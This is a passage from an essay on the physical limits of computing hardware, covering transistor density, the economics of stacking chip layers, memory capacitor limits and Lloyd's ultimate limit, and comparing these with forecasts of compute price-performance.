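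Ho and colleagues estimate that the narrowest possible transistor is between 2.5 and 15 nanometres wide. Packed edge to edge, transistors of those widths would be 45 to 1,600 times as dense as the H100's, an increase that would take 11 to 21 years if density doubled every two years. The industry's own roadmap projects less growth, with the spacing between transistor gates shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. That would increase density about 1.6-fold if the other dimension shrank by the same proportion.

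Stacking is the obvious way to continue. Flash memory already has more than a hundred layers. A hundred layers of logic, each with a billion transistors per square millimetre, would put about 80 trillion transistors on a chip the size of the H100. That is a thousand times as many as the H100 has, an increase equivalent to 20 years of Moore's law. Stacking also shortens the wires between circuits and between processor and memory, which saves energy and lets the processor fetch data faster.

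But each layer still adds manufacturing passes, even in flash memory, which is an unusually easy case because it repeats one simple pattern and works well with large, old-fashioned features. Stacking may therefore do little to reduce cost. Suppose that 30% of the cost of a single-layer chip goes to things all layers can share, such as the silicon wafer and packaging, and that each layer has a 95% chance of working. A working transistor is then about 10% cheaper in a two-layer chip than in a single-layer one. With ten layers, only 60% of chips work, and each working transistor costs 16% more than in a single-layer chip. Manufacturers can avoid some of the waste by testing layers before joining them or by switching off faulty parts. But even with no faults, an unlimited number of layers would cut the cost per transistor by only 30%, unless each layer also became cheaper to make.

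Heat would eventually become a problem too, since ten layers like the H100 would draw 7 kilowatts in the space of one chip. The chip-industry commenter under Barnett's post thought the heat problem was a long way off and that the number of passes would matter much sooner.

Memory has its own size limit. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, which needs enough surface area to hold a detectable charge. Manufacturers have made capacitors taller as the space for each one shrank, and the industry expects them to become about 100 times as tall as they are wide. They can't keep getting narrower and taller for many more generations, so memory will probably need either stacked cells or a different way of storing bits well before 2076.

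### Limits centuries away

The ultimate limits are much further off. Lloyd considered a one-kilogram computer that turned all its mass into energy for calculation. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E ÷ (πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. With E = mc², that gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, about 40 orders of magnitude more than a laptop in 2000.

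Closing that gap takes about 133 doublings. Lloyd estimated that this would take 250 years, which roughly matches a doubling every two years (266 years). The published version, as quoted in Edge's *HOW FAST, HOW SMALL, AND HOW POWERFUL?* (2001), instead gives a doubling time of 18 months. At that rate, the trend would reach the limit around 2200 rather than 2250. Lloyd thought the trend was highly unlikely to last that long.

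*The ultimate speed limit for computers* (Physics Today, 2009) reported a different calculation, in which processors would reach a quantum speed limit in less than a century. Its estimate may differ because it counts the speed of each part instead of the total for many parts working at once. Each bit in Lloyd's machine flips about 10^19 times a second, ten billion times faster than a one-gigahertz chip switches. Chips would need 33 doublings to reach that speed, which would take 66 years at one doubling every two years. Clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s, so chips are no longer on course to reach it in that time.

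| Limit | Improvement left | Date if the trend continues | Within 50 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density in one layer | 45- to 1,600-fold from the H100 | 2033–2043 | Yes |
| Energy efficiency of CMOS | 40- to 1,000-fold from the H100 | 2037–2049 | Yes |
| 16-bit FLOP per dollar with CMOS and electricity at 10 cents | Up to 10^22 FLOP per dollar | 2054–2062, at Cotra's rate | Yes |
| Landauer's limit, with 30 bits erased per 4-bit operation | 500,000-fold from the H100 | 2073 | Just |
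| Lloyd's ultimate limit | 10^40-fold from a laptop in 2000 | 2200–2266 | No |

The nearer limits cut off only the upper side of the statistical range for price-performance. From a starting point of 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the electricity floor limits gains to about 10,000-fold in 16-bit arithmetic, or 170,000-fold for buyers who can switch to 4-bit. The superforecasters' 4,700-fold gain over 50 years is within both limits, while Barnett's 20,000-fold gain is within only the 4-bit limit. Cotra's millionfold gain exceeds both, as does most of the upper half of the random walk's range.
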